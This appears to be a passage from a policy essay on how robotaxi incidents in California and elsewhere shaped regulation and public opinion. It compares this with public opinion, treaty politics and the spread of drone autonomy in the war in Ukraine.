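Experience did not affect every attitude. Three quarters of Americans want to be able to take control of a driverless car if something goes wrong, and the same share want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. Riders and non-riders were equally likely to want these things. This fits Allen and colleagues' second prediction, that a safety record would not remove the wish for human judgment in a crisis. The public can therefore grow more comfortable with driverless cars and still support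 laws that give people some control over them.

### Vivid accidents

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a driverless Cruise car then dragged her 20 feet. Three weeks later, the California DMV suspended Cruise, finding that its vehicles were unsafe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). According to KQED's *California DMV pumps the brakes on Cruise driverless taxis in San Francisco*, Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the collision.

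The department suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and test cars without a driver, but still allowed it to test cars with a driver. In effect, the department required a human monitor at one company because it no longer trusted that company.

San Francisco wanted a broader response than Cruise's suspension. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), City Attorney David Chiu again called on the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises paid passenger services, to reverse the unlimited expansion of autonomous vehicles. The commission instead let Waymo expand to Los Angeles and further down the San Francisco Peninsula in March 2024, and to San José in May 2025.

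The Cruise crash ended Cruise's service but not its main competitor's. Regulators could distinguish between the companies partly because Cruise had misled them. If Cruise had told them everything immediately, they might have punished it less, or they might have asked harder questions about all driverless cars.

As fleets grow, accidents also become more visible, even when the cars get safer. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year, while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling. If a fleet drives six times as far and halves its crash rate, it has three times as many crashes. Residents and reporters see the additional crashes directly, but they learn that the rate fell only if someone calculates it.

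### San Francisco changes its demands

Stalled robotaxis did more than crashes to change politics in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of the city, and traffic lights went dark. More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve the car. Stalled cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

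Waymo told a public hearing in March that it had received so many requests for remote assistance from its cars that staff fell behind on both those requests and calls to its hotline for emergency workers. If, hypothetically, 50 staff each needed two minutes to help a car, they could handle 1,500 requests an hour. That would be plenty on a normal day, but if 1,500 cars needed help at once, the last would wait about an hour. Remote human oversight is therefore weakest when the whole fleet has the same problem. Waymo's representatives would not tell the supervisors how many cars the company had per remote operator.

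It happened again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks on the waterfront. Robotaxis stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that some ran out of battery and that tow trucks, stuck in the same traffic, took three to four hours to remove some of them. The organisers had set up a *geofence*, a digital boundary meant to manage where the cars could go, but it did not prevent the gridlock.

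Waymo was not the only cause of the July 4th traffic problems in San Francisco. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, points out that more people came than expected, many in their own cars. Uber sent the city a letter blaming Waymo for key obstructions, but Uber competes with Waymo for passengers, so it had an obvious reason to blame Waymo.

Four days after the fireworks, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles. He described a "clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers over several months (NHTSA, 2026). Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called the failures unacceptable, rejected the idea that they were rare cases developers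 could leave for later, and promised to meet the companies by the end of the month. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) concluded that Waymo was his main target.

The two incidents also changed the position of San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie. In April 2025, he had invited Waymo onto Market Street, the city's main thoroughfare. The San Francisco Mayor's Office's *Mayor Lurie Welcomes Autonomous Vehicles To Market Street* quotes him calling the cars "safe and sustainable". In July 2026, he asked the state to make companies do four things:

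- keep disabled vehicles from blocking traffic lanes;
- adjust routes and service in real time during an emergency;
- share live operating data with city officials;
- prove through testing that their vehicles can handle large public events.

KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) explains that Lurie had to ask the state because he had little authority over the cars himself. Later that month, he backed a federal bill by Kevin Mullin, the California Democrat who had also asked for more safety data. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) calls this a notable step for a mayor who had promoted the technology companies' success.

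Lurie changed his position, but he still wanted robotaxis in San Francisco. His demands concerned what they do when something unusual happens, and he did not ask for a ban or for a human in every car. The firefighters' union was more sceptical, and its president said the technology was not ready.

### Why the state acted on freeways

On 14 August, six weeks after the gridlock, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion into more of California, including San Diego, in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). It did so despite objections from San Diego's transit agency, which had argued that stalled cars could block its buses and trams, that robotaxis would harm the taxi trade, and that cities should have a say.

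The commission's staff rejected these objections without judging their merits. They said that the Department of Motor Vehicles was responsible for road safety, and that the effect on taxis and the question of local control belonged in a separate policymaking process. In May, however, they had asked Waymo how it would protect riders during a major disruption.

Three months later, the department banned Waymo from California's freeways. Three of its robotaxis had entered an active construction zone near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June over the same kind of mistake.

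The incidents Waymo described involved no collisions or injuries. The department acted because the cars kept making a dangerous mistake after the company had tried to fix it. That was reasonable, because a crash rate averaged over millions of miles can hide a serious weakness in one situation. Construction workers would have little protection from a car travelling at freeway speed.

The ban took effect on 11 November 2026 and will last until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo still runs on ordinary streets, and it planned to continue freeway tests with a person behind the wheel.

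A Waymo backed through the crossing gates of a San Diego tram line on 16 November, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026). San Diego's officials saw this as another reason to seek local powers. A city council member had begun discussing a change in the law with state legislators.

### Threatened jobs

Accidents usually lead to demands that a company can meet by improving its cars. But better cars do not satisfy people who fear for their jobs, because a more capable robotaxi is a stronger competitor. HealthDay's *Most Americans say they don't trust driverless cars* (2026) reports that most of the 4,631 American adults questioned in 2021 worried that driverless cars would lead to job losses, and many thought the cars could worsen income inequality.

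These fears have had the most effect where elected politicians decide. New York's governor withdrew her robotaxi plan, and unions there are still pushing to contain the industry. Minneapolis came close to requiring human monitors. But California regulators set aside the same concern when San Diego's taxi committee raised it, because they were checking only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing rules.

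More driving work is also at stake now. *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Waymo's fleet grew from 700 vehicles in early 2025 to about 4,000 in September 2026. Goldman Sachs expects robotaxis to have about 8% of the US rideshare market by 2030, up from less than 1% in 2025. If that forecast is right, drivers' opposition will probably grow over the next few years, however safe the cars become.

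### Competition and sunk investment

Competition with other countries has mostly pushed governments towards looser rules. In the letter scolding the companies, Morrison also took credit for ensuring that American developers do not face stricter rules than their foreign competitors. Besides dropping the brake pedal requirement, his agency wants to remove other requirements written for human drivers, such as those for mirrors. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists changes to many other standards, including those for windscreen wipers and sun visors.

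The agency also plans new rules on how the cars behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and to finish before President Trump's term ends. If both plans succeed, federal law will shift toward regulating the car's behavior rather than its equipment. But the first plan would allow cars without the manual controls that three quarters of Americans want.

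Past investment makes a late ban harder. David Collingridge described this problem, now called *Collingridge's dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

Waymo's application to expand in California shows how a technology gains defenders. It drew 29 letters of support and two protests. The supporters included chambers of commerce, Mothers Against Drunk Driving, cycling groups and organisations for blind people. Some had ties to Waymo, such as LightHouse for the Blind, which belongs to the company's accessibility network. But blind people who can now travel alone would still lose something important if the cars disappeared.

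Minneapolis considered requiring human monitors early in Waymo's testing there. Waymo had begun with fewer than ten cars, all with drivers, so the rule would have taken nothing away from existing passengers. A similar rule in San Francisco would take away a service that many residents use. This may partly explain why Minneapolis debated what amounted to a ban while San Francisco asked for better behaviour. Another explanation is that companies chose to start in places that already welcomed them.

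Regulators can reduce Collingridge's dilemma by keeping permission easy to withdraw. California stopped Waymo's freeway service without closing the rest of its business, and it suspended Cruise with immediate effect. When a permit covers only certain roads or conditions, a regulator can respond to new evidence without having to choose between full approval and a total ban.

### Public opinion on autonomous weapons

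Many people have ridden in a robotaxi, but hardly anyone has direct experience of autonomous weapons, so polls about the weapons mostly measure what people think of the idea. Ipsos polls found that 56% of people across 23 countries opposed them in 2017, 61% across 26 countries in 2018, and 62% across 28 countries in a poll that ended in early 2021. Campaigners for a ban commissioned the two later polls. The list of countries changed each time, so the small rise may not reflect a real change in opinion. In the last poll, about two thirds of opponents objected that machines should not be allowed to kill, which is close to Asaro's argument.

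Survey answers about autonomous weapons change when the question includes a military reason for them. *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports two survey experiments that described different circumstances to different groups of Americans. Support for developing the weapons rose significantly when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. People were also much more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect American troops.

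The two results are compatible. Most people dislike the idea of a machine that kills by itself, but many will accept one if the alternative seems to be losing soldiers or falling behind an enemy. A government that wants autonomous weapons can therefore expect public opposition to weaken in a crisis, which is also when a ban would matter most. All three Ipsos polls came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so they cannot show how opinion changed during that crisis.

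### The war in Ukraine

The war has given armies a practical reason to want autonomy. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a small attack drone often loses its signal as it approaches its target. Engineers responded with software that locks onto a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone for the last part of the flight.

In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Units could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. An army under attack would find it very hard to give up an advantage of that size.

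The description of autonomous weapons that experts agreed on in September 2026 probably does not cover these drones, because a person still picks the specific target. But a drone that can follow one tank without a radio link would need only a small change to search for any tank, and then the description would apply. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous drones were "a logical and inevitable next step".

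Ukraine's government also wants limits. In September 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky told the UN General Assembly that global rules for AI in weapons were as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Asking for rules is consistent with developing the weapons, because Ukraine cannot safely stop while Russia continues but would benefit from a rule that bound both countries in practice.

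The war in Ukraine has changed what armies do more clearly than how governments vote. In the General Assembly's First Committee, 164 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and 163 supported the one in October 2026. The biggest country to withdraw its support was the United States, which voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but against in 2025. That switch followed a change of president, so the war is not the obvious explanation. Russia had opposed new binding rules for years before it invaded.

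### Whether bans hold under threat

A threatened state might leave a treaty that banned some autonomous weapons. Landmines are the best recent test of this, because the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines, which also kill with no human in the loop.

In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the growing military threat from Russia, which never joined it. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Ukraine tried to suspend its obligations under the Mine Ban Treaty, although the treaty does not let a state complete its withdrawal during a war.

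These cases weaken the prospects for a ban on autonomous weapons. The five states that left were democracies that usually support international law, and none of them was under attack. They concluded that they might need mines to defend a long border against a larger army that had never given up mines. They could use the same reasoning about drones that keep working under jamming, and Bondar's figures suggest that such drones may be worth more to them than mines.

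But about 160 states stayed in the treaty. Over more than 25 years, it also led its members to destroy tens of millions of mines, so a state that leaves has to buy or make new ones. A state that abandoned a ban on autonomous weapons could instead add autonomy to ordinary drones with a software update. Other states would therefore have less warning that it had changed its mind, and it would be more likely to have the means to act.

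A treaty on autonomous weapons could require several years' notice before withdrawal, rather than the six months required by the Mine Ban Treaty. That might deter a hasty exit, but it could also discourage threatened states from joining. A narrower ban would require them to give up less. States on Russia's border would probably find it easier to give up tiny drones that hunt individual people than drones that attack tanks, so a ban on only the tiny drones would be more likely to survive a crisis.

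### Bans, narrower duties or looser rules

Experience with autonomous vehicles has mostly led to narrower duties, such as answering emergency calls quickly and removing stalled cars. The bans that followed accidents applied to one company or one kind of road, and regulators left a way to lift them. Meanwhile, federal officials have begun to loosen rules on vehicle design. Experience with autonomous weapons has not yet produced a ban or a new binding duty, and the threat from Russia has weakened two existing bans on other weapons.

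| Event | What people demanded | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| London tests driverless trains, 1964 | Workers and passengers wanted to keep drivers | Automatic trains with a driver in the cab |
| A Cruise car drags a pedestrian, October 2023 | San Francisco wanted the state to reverse the expansion of all driverless services | The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and let Waymo expand |
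| Power cut in San Francisco, December 2025 | City officials wanted faster responses and better communication | Questions to Waymo about disruptions; later, SB 1246 on remote staff and local technicians |
| Gridlock in San Francisco, July 2026 | Mayor Lurie wanted proof that the cars could handle large events | The state approved Waymo's expansion in August; SB 1246 let cities seek penalties for blocking emergency workers |
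| Interference with emergency workers, 2026 | NHTSA told developers to fix the problem immediately | Work on federal behaviour standards, alongside looser design rules |
| Waymo begins testing in Minneapolis, November 2025 | Drivers and council members wanted a human monitor in every robotaxi | The council passed the rule and the mayor vetoed it |
| Waymos enter a freeway construction zone, November 2026 | The California DMV wanted evidence of effective corrections | A ban on freeways until Waymo provides it |
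| Jamming makes autonomous drones valuable in Ukraine | Ukraine's president called for global rules | More autonomy in use; two more years of talks in Geneva |
| Russia threatens its neighbours | Border states wanted more means of defence | Five states left the Mine Ban Treaty |
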